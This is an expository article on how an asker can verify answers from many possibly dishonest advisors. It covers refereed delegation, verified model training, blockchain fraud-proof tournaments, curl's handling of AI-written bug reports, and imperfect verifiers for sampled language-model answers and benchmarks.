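| 3 | 687,194,767,360 | Same | 137,438,953,472 |
| 4 | 755,914,244,096 | Different | 68,719,476,736 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 40 | 699,999,999,999 or 700,000,000,000 | Same or different | 1 |

After 40 rounds and 80 replies, one step is left, and the asker runs it. At 1,000 steps a second, the asker would need 35 years to run the whole program.

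The liar can change its answers during the search, but this doesn't help. The asker always keeps one point where the servers agree and a later one where they differ. The honest server reports only correct states, so any state they agree on is correct. The search therefore ends on a single step that starts from a correct state, and running that step confirms what the honest server said.

A state can take up gigabytes, so the servers send a *hash* instead, a short string of digits computed from the state. With a good hash function, finding two states with the same hash is infeasible. To run the last step, the asker needs only the few memory cells that the step uses. The servers therefore compute the hash using a *Merkle tree*. They hash the cells in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. To prove what one of $2^{30}$ cells contains, a server sends the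 cell and 30 other hashes, and the asker uses them to recompute the hash at the top.

The asker has to assume that the liars can't break the hash function, which wasn't necessary when checking an answer only meant multiplying two factors. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) also gives a one-round protocol without this assumption, but only for certain computations that finish very quickly when many processors share the work. It also describes Quin, a working version of the halving protocol for ordinary Windows programs, and the researchers tested Quin on cloud servers.

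Kol and Raz independently found a similar one-round protocol and showed that more rounds allow shorter messages. If a computation has $d$ layers of operations, and each layer has to wait for the one before, the parties in an $r$-round protocol exchange about $d^{1/r}$ bits, times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the computation. With a million layers, $d^{1/r}$ is a million for one round, 1,000 for two and 100 for three.

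If the asker can look up individual items, halving works without hashes. Canetti uses it to add up $2^d$ numbers in $d$ rounds. One advisor claims a total for the whole list and for each half, and the other points to a half whose total is wrong. The first advisor then splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which the asker looks up. The advisors then swap roles.

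Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 6, which add up to 16. A liar claims that the total is 17, with 8 for the first half and 9 for the second. The honest advisor points to the second half. The liar splits 9 into 2 and 7, the honest advisor points to the 7, and the asker looks up the last number and finds a 6. If the claimed total is wrong and the claimed halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. But if the honest advisor had pointed to the first half by mistake, the liar could have given the true numbers, 3 and 5, and avoided being caught.

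### Checking who trained a model correctly

Training a large AI model takes many steps, and the customer who pays for it usually can't repeat them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this kind of work. The customer, or a neutral referee with little computing power, gives the same training job to two or more servers. If their results differ, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, and then the operation within that step.

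Hashing the model after every step would be slow, since each hash takes about 15 seconds for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Each server therefore saves only a few checkpoints at first. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and the servers save 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The referee compares these and tells the servers to repeat the 400 steps in dispute, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. It then compares the new checkpoints and has the servers repeat the 20 steps still in dispute. Each server repeats 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. With 100 checkpoints at each level, each server repeats only about 1% of the job, but storing the checkpoints for the eight-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

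A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. Each server sends a hash for every operation, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. If the servers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the earlier operation or checkpoint it came from. The referee has to run the operation only if the servers agree on its inputs but disagree on its output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

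Refereed delegation assumes that two honest servers always get exactly the same result, but different graphics chips may add numbers in different orders, and computers round after each addition. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, for example,

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1,$$

$$100{,}000{,}000 + (-100{,}000{,}000 + 1) = 0.$$

In the second line, the sum in brackets is −99,999,999, which the computer rounds to −100,000,000. Over a long training run, such differences would make honest servers disagree, and the referee would reject one of them as a liar. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions wherever it affects the result. The chip can then do less of the work in parallel, which makes the program slower. They measured how much longer RepOps took than standard software on two Nvidia chips, using DistilBERT, a small language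 model with 66 million parameters, and a Llama model with a billion:

| Task | Extra time on a T4 (16 GB) | Extra time on an A100 (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Running DistilBERT | 74% | 84% |
| Training DistilBERT | 258% | 312% |
| Running Llama (1 billion parameters) | 218% | 58% |
| Training Llama (1 billion parameters) | 374% | 67% |

For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, on an A100 with more memory, running the model took 98% longer and fine-tuning it took 126% longer.

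Since at least two servers have to do the job, the total computing time at least doubles again. For the one-billion-parameter model, training takes about 3.3 times as much computing time as an ordinary run on one server with the A100, and about 9.5 times as much with the T4. A cryptographic proof would need only one server, which wouldn't have to be honest, but according to Arun and colleagues, producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing time as running the program. Their training tests used only one chip per server, while large models are trained on many chips at once, and they left that case for later work.

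If all the servers are dishonest and disagree, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong result. If they all send the same wrong result, no dispute starts. Servers that use the same data centre could also suffer the same fault, so the customer needs servers that are unlikely to fail or cheat together.

### What the honest advisor now has to do

An honest advisor with a certificate can send it and leave. Frank Nelson Cole died in 1926, but his factors still prove that $2^{67}-1$ is composite. In a dispute, the honest advisor has to stay online until the end, because the asker treats a missing reply as a loss. An attacker can make the asker believe the liar by cutting off the honest advisor partway through the dispute. If the honest advisor has a certificate, the attacker has to cut them off before it arrives.

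The honest advisor also has to answer questions that it couldn't predict. In *Verde*, it has to keep the checkpoints and be ready to repeat part of the training after the job is finished. When the task is to add up a list, it has to find the liar's error as well as know the right total.

An honest advisor needs to know how to win the game, not just who can win it. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones and try to connect opposite sides of a board. The first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could use it instead, since an extra stone never hurts. But this argument doesn't show which moves win, and on large boards nobody knows them. An advisor who correctly says that the first player wins could still lose the game to a liar who plays better, and the asker would then believe the liar. Édouard Lucas would have had the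 same problem with $2^{67}-1$, which he proved composite without finding its factors.

Mistakes also matter more, because a single bad move can lose a game, whereas an advisor who sends a faulty certificate can correct it and try again. If an advisor has an independent 99% chance of finding the right move on each turn, the chance of getting through 40 turns without a mistake is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%.

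All this takes effort, and the proofs assume that the honest advisor makes it. Canetti notes that refereed protocols often seem to work even when both advisors act out of self-interest, as long as they want opposite results. A version of refereed delegation is already used commercially, with competing servers that earn more for correct answers. Arun and colleagues expect their system to need payments too, both for the original computation and for answering the referee's questions.

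## What do large numbers of liars cost the asker?

A sound checker rejects every false answer, but each liar can make the asker run one more check. If a million advisors reply and each check takes a millisecond, checking all the answers takes about 17 minutes. If each check takes an expert an hour, the job takes a million hours, or 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The proof that one honest advisor is enough holds in both cases, but in the second, checking all the answers would take one expert longer than a lifetime.

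Suppose that checking one reply takes the asker effort $c$, and producing one false reply takes a liar effort $g$. Then $n$ false replies take the asker $nc$ to check and the liars $ng$ to produce. Liars can submit random digits as a certificate, so the asker isn't protected even if valid certificates are extremely hard to find. If a false reply takes a second to generate and an hour to check, a liar can generate enough of them in 33 minutes to fill a year of an expert's working time.

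### Random order and early stopping

An asker who reads replies in order of arrival gives liars an easy way to cause delay, since they can all reply before the honest advisor does. Shuffling the replies prevents this. The asker can also stop at the first valid certificate, because one is enough. If $k$ of the $n$ replies are valid, the asker reaches the first of them after an average of

$$\frac{n+1}{k+1}$$

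checks. With one valid certificate among a million replies, this is about 500,000 checks, which only cuts the expert's 114 years to 57. With 99 valid certificates, it is about 10,000 checks, or 14 months without a break.

The asker can stop early only if a valid certificate exists. If the statement is false, there is none, so the asker has to check every reply before concluding "no". If just one of the million replies contains a valid certificate, an expert who gives up after 2,000 has only a 0.2% chance of finding it, so failing to find one is almost no evidence that none exists.

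An asker who wants the best solution can have every advisor state a score, sort the submissions by stated score, and check them from the top. The asker accepts the first valid submission that really has its stated score. If the honest advisor's solution hasn't been checked by then, its stated score is no higher, so it can't be better. Liars who claim modest scores then add no checks, but each liar who exaggerates still adds one.

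### Fees and deposits

The asker can also charge each advisor an entry fee equal to the cost of one check, so that the fees cover the checking however many liars reply. If each check takes an expert one hour at $100 an hour, a million false replies would cost the liars $100 million, which the asker could use to hire more experts. But an honest advisor has to pay the fee too, and may decide not to reply.

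A deposit is fairer, because the asker returns it if the certificate passes. A complete checker accepts every certificate from an honest advisor, so only liars lose money. But the honest advisor still needs the money in advance, so someone who knows the answer but can't afford the deposit can't help the asker. Deposits also work badly if the checker is a person who sometimes rejects good evidence.

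Neither method stops a liar who expects to gain more from false replies than they cost to send. If each reply requires a deposit of $d$, a liar with a budget of $B$ can still send $B/d$ false replies.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of NP-completeness, described an extreme case, a search method that treats every possible computer program as an advisor. Almost all of these programs crash, run forever or print nonsense, and the asker doesn't know which ones are any good.

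The asker can't divide time equally among infinitely many programs, so it gives each program $p$ a share of $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1.

The search can run in phases. In phase $k$, the asker starts every program $p$ of up to $k$ bits and checks anything it prints. Running $p$ and checking its output are together limited to $2^{k-|p|}$ steps, where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits, so phase $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps in total. The asker stops when an output passes the check.

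Suppose some program $p$ would find a valid certificate, and the asker could check it, within $t$ steps. The program succeeds at the latest in the first phase where $2^{k-|p|} \ge t$. In that phase, $2^k$ is less than $2 \cdot 2^{|p|}t$, and all the phases so far add up to less than twice $2^k$. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

$$4 \cdot 2^{|p|} \cdot t$$

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. One good program is enough, and the infinitely many bad ones only add the factor in front of $t$. This factor depends on the length of the program but not on the puzzle. As puzzles get larger, the search is therefore as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant factor, even if nobody has ever written that program. If P = NP, Levin's method already finds certificates for NP problems in polynomial time, although it runs forever when there is no certificate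 to find.

Running times stated "up to a constant factor" leave out the constant, but in practice it makes the method useless for all but the shortest programs. If a 20-bit program finds the certificate in one second, the search may take four million seconds, or about seven weeks. For a 100-bit program, about the length of a dozen typed characters, the bound is $5 \times 10^{30}$ seconds, or about ten trillion times the age of the universe. For a one-kilobyte program, the factor has more than 2,400 digits.

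Unequal shares are still useful in less extreme cases. If an advisor is guaranteed a fraction $w$ of the asker's time, checking that advisor's reply takes at most $1/w$ times as long as it would if nobody else had replied. An asker could reserve half the time for advisors who have sent valid certificates before and share the other half among newcomers. A large number of newcomers would then at most double the wait for the established advisors, though an honest newcomer could still wait a very long time.

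### Floods of false claims on a blockchain

*Sybils* are multiple identities that one attacker controls. They are a serious problem for optimistic rollups, where results stand unless somebody objects. An attacker can use them to post thousands of different false results, and each one may need its own dispute.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, whose halving method these disputes use, suggested two ways for an honest party to deal with many opponents. It can dispute them one at a time, which may take far too long, or all at once, which may require more resources than it has.

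*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could have delayed results in Arbitrum's original rollup. One of the attacker's $N$ identities backs a false result, and the other $N-1$ back the true one. The first identity disputes the others one at a time, and each of them loses on purpose as slowly as the rules allow. The delay lasts about $2N$ *challenge periods* of about a week each, or 20 weeks for ten identities. Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group of known organisations take part.

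Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, found a way to stop accomplices from losing on purpose. Each party commits in advance to a full history of the computation by publishing one hash that covers the state after every step. During a dispute, every answer must match this hash. Someone who backs the true history can no longer misrepresent it, so the blockchain can eliminate false claims regardless of who made them. Honest parties also share a single claim, and any of them can defend it without trusting the others.

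The blockchain can settle the competing claims with a knockout tournament. In each round, it pairs up the remaining claims, holds one dispute per pair, and drops the losers. False claims eliminate one another, while the honest party defends the true claim once per round and always wins. A million claims take 20 rounds, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million, so the honest party faces 20 disputes instead of a million. Doubling the number of Sybils adds only one more.

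Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT) have two drawbacks. First, they require hashing the state after every step, which takes much more work than hashing only the final state. Nehab and Teixeira reduce this work by hashing the state after only some of the steps at first and filling in the disputed stretch later. Second, they are slow, because every round must allow for the attacker blocking the honest party's messages for up to a week.

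Dave is a later design from the same group. According to *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), the design settles disputes within two to five challenge periods for any realistic number of Sybils. In each round, which is much shorter than a week, the blockchain divides the surviving claims into small groups and matches each claim against every other claim in its group. A claim that fails to win its group gets a mark against it but stays in the dispute. The blockchain eliminates a claim only when it has more marks than a week of blocked messages could explain. The attacker can therefore block messages for only one week over the whole dispute, instead of a new week in each round.

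Cost and delay in Dave both grow with the logarithm of what the attacker spends. In return, the honest party may have to play several matches at once, typically one, three or seven. It must also produce an expensive cryptographic proof, like those used in ZK rollups, but only at the end of a match, for the last disputed stretch of the computation.

### Buying a fixed time limit

Offchain Labs, the developer of Arbitrum, designed BoLD to replace its original system. BoLD also makes parties commit to the whole history, but the honest side disputes all the false claims at the same time instead of in a tournament. This takes at most two challenge periods, one for raising disputes and one for resolving them, no matter how many false claims there are. But the honest side's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's.

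BoLD limits the flood by requiring large deposits, or bonds. Arbitrum sized them so that an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the honest side, a *resource ratio* of 10. In Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* example, defending against a $1 billion attack takes about $100 million in bonds. The defenders get their money back and the attacker loses everything, but the defenders must first raise that money in about a week.

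Nehab and colleagues, who work for Cartesi, the project behind PRT and Dave, are less optimistic about BoLD, a rival protocol. They calculated in 2024 that BoLD's defenders would need at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose, so an attacker with about 7.5 times the defenders' money could exhaust their funds and win. In Dave, by their analysis, extra money buys the attacker only a slightly longer delay. They suggest defining "one honest player" as an amount of resources rather than a person, because an honest party that runs out of money can't finish the dispute.

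*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, compares the designs when an attacker burns a million ETH, Ethereum's currency. One of them, from Optimism, another rollup developer, requires a bond for every move in a dispute.

| Design | Bond for a claim | Honest side's expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 ETH | 1,000,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 ETH | 150,000 ETH | 1 week |
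| PRT (one level) | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 3 weeks |

The honest side gets its expenses back after winning. Much of the difference in scale comes from the bonds, since a million ETH pays for a million false claims in PRT but only 277 in BoLD.

BoLD now runs on Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main rollup. At launch, The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* put the limit for disputes at about 12 days. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* adds a two-day grace period in which a security council can step in. With challenge periods of 6.4 days, the worst case is nearly 15 days.

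In November 2026 the FAQ still listed a bond of 3,600 ETH for posting a result, with further bonds of 555 and 79 ETH at the lower levels of a dispute. It also lists 1,110 ETH in challenge bonds for fully resolving a dispute, which doesn't match one bond at each level. Anyone can run a program that watches for false results without paying a bond, but the program only raises an alarm. A watcher without 3,600 ETH has to pool money with others to post the correct result.

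Arbitrum recommended keeping an approved list for its smaller chain, Nova, which held about $46 million at the time, compared with $17 billion on Arbitrum One. Bonds large enough to deter Sybils would have been a significant share of the funds on Nova, and smaller bonds would have made it cheap to cause delays.

Arbitrum also pays defenders only 1% of the bonds that an attacker loses. A larger reward would make attacks cheaper, because the attacker can post the correct claim under another name and collect the reward.

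PRT has been running on Ethereum since 8 November 2025 in an application that Cartesi set up as a target. L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2* describes the application's locked funds as an open bounty for anyone who can break the system, and warns users not to deposit money they aren't willing to donate.

### Human checkers at curl

Deposits and tournaments work because a blockchain can check the last step of a dispute automatically. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program used in billions of devices and applications, have to check security reports themselves. In April 2019 they began paying bug bounties, which are rewards for finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Of the first 477 reports, 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, 311 described neither, and one was still open.

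According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, curl's bug bounty worked well until AI made it easy to write convincing false reports. In July 2025, Stenberg had estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight AI-written false reports had arrived in the previous week, and some members of the seven-person security team had only about three hours a week for curl. Obvious rubbish took a few minutes to dismiss, but a long and plausible report could take far longer to refute.

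The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. The team therefore had to read more than 20 reports on average to find a real vulnerability, up from six or seven. Many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping, but a false report takes just as long to check when it is sincere.

Banning people achieved little because they could open a new account the next week. Stenberg decided against an entry fee because handling international payments, refunds and complaints would have made more work, and the fee would have kept out some people with real findings. Instead, the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform it had used to receive reports. By then it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the programme and paid more than $100,000.

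Code changes from outsiders caused much less trouble. About 200 automated jobs tested each change, and nobody had to read it until it passed. The maintainers had no similarly easy way to check claims about security.

The false reports then almost disappeared. The project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have helped, but better AI tools probably did too. When Stenberg asked other open-source projects, people from Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many more said they had seen the same change.

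The maintainers' workload grew anyway. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by May more than one came each day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Almost all the reporters used AI. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August so that the maintainers could rest. Customers with paid support contracts were exempt.

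The reports now usually came with a *reproducer*, a short program or set of commands that triggers the problem. A reproducer is a good certificate that something goes wrong, but a person still has to decide whether the problem endangers anyone. The fix was usually quick, but Stenberg (2026), in the October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, said that making this decision took hours to days per report.

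From 26 October the project asked people to submit all but the most serious reports in public, hoping to spread the work of assessing them over more people. More than 90% of the reports in recent years had been minor enough to submit this way. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledged that public reporting would not reduce the work per report and would give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the fix came out.

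Two days after announcing the change, Stenberg (2026) explained in *ignore the slop* that ignoring AI-written reports was not an option, because they were typically accurate and refusing to read them would leave users exposed to real flaws.

The curl project had signed up for scans by Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, and on 5 November it received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have introduced the flaw it was meant to remove. So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but only one in nine was a vulnerability, partly because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as one.

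A month later the scanner sent 25 more findings, all low severity. The maintainers were preparing a release and already had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with it. They put off all 25 until after the release, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, reported.

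## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

A checker that runs quickly can still give wrong verdicts. If it accepts a false certificate, a liar can deceive the asker. If it rejects a valid one, the honest advisor's reply doesn't help the asker. The proof that one honest advisor is enough assumes that the checker makes neither mistake.

### Errors that happen by chance

Some checkers save work by making random choices. Suppose advisors offer the product of two large matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the asker doesn't have time to multiply them. In a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, the asker picks a column $r$ of random 0s and 1s, then compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, where $C$ is the proposed product. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million steps, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. The two results always match if $C$ is right,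 and they differ for at least half of the possible choices of $r$ if $C$ is wrong.

For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a liar changes the 50 to 51. If the second entry of $r$ is 0, the last column of $C$ has no effect on $Cr$, and the false product passes. If the entry is 1, the result is too high by one, and the asker rejects the product. The same reasoning covers any wrong product. If a column contains a mistake and the coins for all the other columns are fixed, at most one of the two values for the remaining coin can make the results match.

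If each false reply has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of passing, the chance that at least one of $N$ false replies passes is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a single liar almost always fails, but at least one of 1,000 liars succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 succeeds more than 99% of the time.

The asker can fix this by repeating the test with fresh coin flips and accepting only products that pass every round. A false product passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$, so the chance that any of $N$ liars succeeds is at most $N/2^k$. To keep this below one in a million with a million liars, the asker needs $2^k$ to be at least $10^{12}$, which takes 40 rounds. If the number of liars doubles, one more round is enough. The asker still accepts the honest advisor's answer, because a correct product passes every round.

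The asker has to toss the coins after the replies arrive, because a liar who knew in advance that the second entry of $r$ would be 0 could put anything in the last column.

### Flaws that repetition misses

Repetition works because the checker's coin flips vary from round to round. But if the checker's rules are wrong, it makes the same mistake in every round. For example, a factor checker that doesn't rule out 1 will accept a prime as composite no matter how many times the asker repeats the check.

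A single liar who finds such a flaw can fool the asker. A liar with a copy of the checker can also test replies privately and send only one that passes. Suppose a checker that uses no randomness wrongly accepts one in a million of the replies a liar's program generates. At 1,000 attempts a second, the liar needs about 17 minutes on average to find one that passes. The asker never sees the failed attempts, so they can't judge the risk by counting the replies that arrive.

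A checker's low error rate on mistakes that people or programs happen to make can be misleading, because a liar looks for wrong answers that the checker misses.

### When the checker rejects a valid certificate

Suppose the checker rejects a valid certificate with probability $\delta$. If only one advisor is honest, the asker misses the right answer with probability $\delta$, even if the liars do nothing.

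If the rejection was bad luck, the honest advisor can send the certificate again. But the asker can no longer demand a pass in every round, because a valid certificate with a 1% chance of failing each round has a 33% chance of failing at least one of 40. Instead, the asker should accept replies that pass at least three-quarters of the rounds. A valid certificate passes about 99% of rounds and a false one about half, so this threshold separates them if there are enough rounds.

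If the checker's rules are wrong, sending the same certificate again won't help. The honest advisor has to find a different certificate that the checker accepts, or persuade the asker to use another checker.

Using several different checkers is also the usual defence against a flaw in one of them. If $m$ checkers make independent mistakes and the asker requires all of them to accept, a false reply passes with probability $\varepsilon^m$, but a valid certificate fails with probability $1-(1-\delta)^m$. The table shows the results for three checkers that each accept 5% of false replies and reject 5% of valid certificates.

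| The asker accepts if | A given false reply passes | At least one of 1,000 false replies passes | The honest advisor's certificate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts (only one used) | 5% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| All three accept | 0.0125% | 12% | 14% |
| At least two of the three accept | 0.7% | over 99.9% | 0.7% |
| At least one of the three accepts | 14% | over 99.9% | 0.0125% |

Accepting a reply when a majority of checkers approve it seems the best compromise for one reply, but it is far too lenient for a thousand. Requiring all three checkers to approve a reply works much better against the liars, but it rejects the honest advisor one time in seven. With ten such checkers, it would reject the honest advisor 40% of the time.

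These figures depend on the checkers making different mistakes. Three copies of the same program are no better than one, and checkers that look different may still make the same mistakes.

### Many attempts by one model

AI researchers have tested imperfect checkers on a large scale by asking a language model the same question many times. The model's answers vary at random, so each attempt can stand for an advisor. *Coverage*, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, is how often an asker with a perfect checker would succeed. The wrong answers are mistakes rather than lies, so a checker that does well in these experiments could still fail against dishonest advisors.

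In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave competition maths problems to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to select the right answers by majority vote and with *reward models*, models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved more went from selecting a right answer for 40.50% of problems to 41.41%. For more than half of the problems, neither method selected a right answer, although the model had almost always produced one.

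In the same year, Stroebl and colleagues, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), studied checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers, such as incomplete tests for computer programs. They found that these errors limit accuracy however many attempts the model makes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, the checker accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the asker picks at random among the accepted answers. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of picking a right answer approaches

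$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the limit is two-thirds. Ten attempts already reach 51%, and going beyond 100 adds almost nothing.

A checker's mistakes do more harm with one honest advisor than with a model that makes repeated attempts. More attempts by a model usually produce more right answers along with the wrong ones, but adding liars alongside a single honest advisor reduces the share of right answers, which also lowers the limit.

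*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures what happens as one checker gets worse. A model with about a billion parameters answered grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset 32 times each. The researchers took a perfect checker, flipped some of its verdicts, and let it choose among the answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
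| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at the format | 21.3% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| A single attempt | 20.9% |

Using the checker worked better than taking a vote when the checker was wrong 10% of the time, but worse when it was wrong 30% of the time. The checker that tested only the format was hardly better than none, since a neatly presented answer can easily be wrong.

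Some of the damage comes from questions with very few right answers. Suppose only one of the 32 attempts is right and each of the checker's verdicts has an independent 10% chance of being flipped. The checker accepts the right answer 90% of the time, but it also accepts about three wrong ones on average. An asker who picks at random among the accepted answers is right about 27% of the time.

A vote can do badly on these questions too. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with a model trained to judge answers, again with 32 attempts, and leaves out questions where the attempts were all right or all wrong. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the trained checker did so 3.1% of the time. When right answers were in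 the minority, the vote still chose one 38.8% of the time, which can happen when the wrong answers differ from one another. The overall results imply that the checker chose a right answer in about 93% of those cases.

On GSM8K, the trained checker and the vote scored almost the same overall, 76.5% and 75.4%. The checker did better when right answers were in the minority (about 38% against 19.3%) but worse when they were in the majority (92.7% against 99.7%). An asker might therefore prefer the vote if they expect mostly honest advisors, but should prefer the checker if they expect one honest advisor among many liars, although it would still often be wrong.

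A weak checker can also do worse overall than a vote. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters chose among their own answers, and their choices were 8 to 17 points less accurate than a majority vote. The researchers nearly missed this because their scoring program mistakenly ignored the models' choices and counted the majority answer instead. They noticed the error only when two figures that should have differed were identical to the decimal place in all four settings.

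### Checkers that share a blind spot

The most direct evidence on combining checkers comes from Iyengar, who examined how eight language models judged answers from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so if the judges had made independent mistakes, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer only about 15% of the time.

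A majority vote among several judges amplifies whatever most judges believe. If a wrong answer convinces 60% of the judges, a majority of nine calls to random judges accepts it 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single call. If it convinces only 40%, the majority accepts it 27% of the time. On MATH-500, moving from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, while the success rate hardly changed.

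The same procedure helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. With 64 attempts per question, the success rate rose by 4.8 points. According to Iyengar, extra calls make the accepted answers less reliable when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The asker can check whether this happens by testing the judges on questions with known answers.

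A simple vote also gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one, a problem that *FUSE* (2026) tries to solve without using any known answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) had proposed Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak checkers into one. Whether this helps can depend on the questions. Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when the judges chose. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, while a single judge reached 46–49%.

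A checker can also make mistakes more often when the advisors get stronger, even if the checker itself stays the same. Stroebl and colleagues noticed that wrong programs written by better models are more likely to pass the tests. Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. The original tests acted as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. An error rate measured on weak advisors may therefore be far too low for strong ones, even when no advisor is trying to deceive.

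### Tests that reject correct programs

Stroebl and colleagues point out that false rejections matter less when a model can make many attempts, because it can keep trying until the checker accepts a right answer. An honest advisor with only one certificate can't do this, and more attempts don't help a model if the checker rejects every reasonable solution.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI, 93 software developers helped select the problems, and three reviewed each one. Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and it now marks the whole benchmark "flawed".

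That mark follows an audit by OpenAI, which had created the selection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). OpenAI chose the 138 because they were difficult, so this isn't the rate for the whole set, but those 82 alone are 16% of the set's 500 problems.

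In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem was to write a tool that reads type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a model that wrote a working solution under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things the description didn't require. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

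A model could still pass if it had seen the original solution during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. Such a checker rejects advisors who solve the problem as stated but don't know what else the tests expect.

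The tests can also pass inadequate changes. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review changes that had passed and found that many were not good enough to merge.

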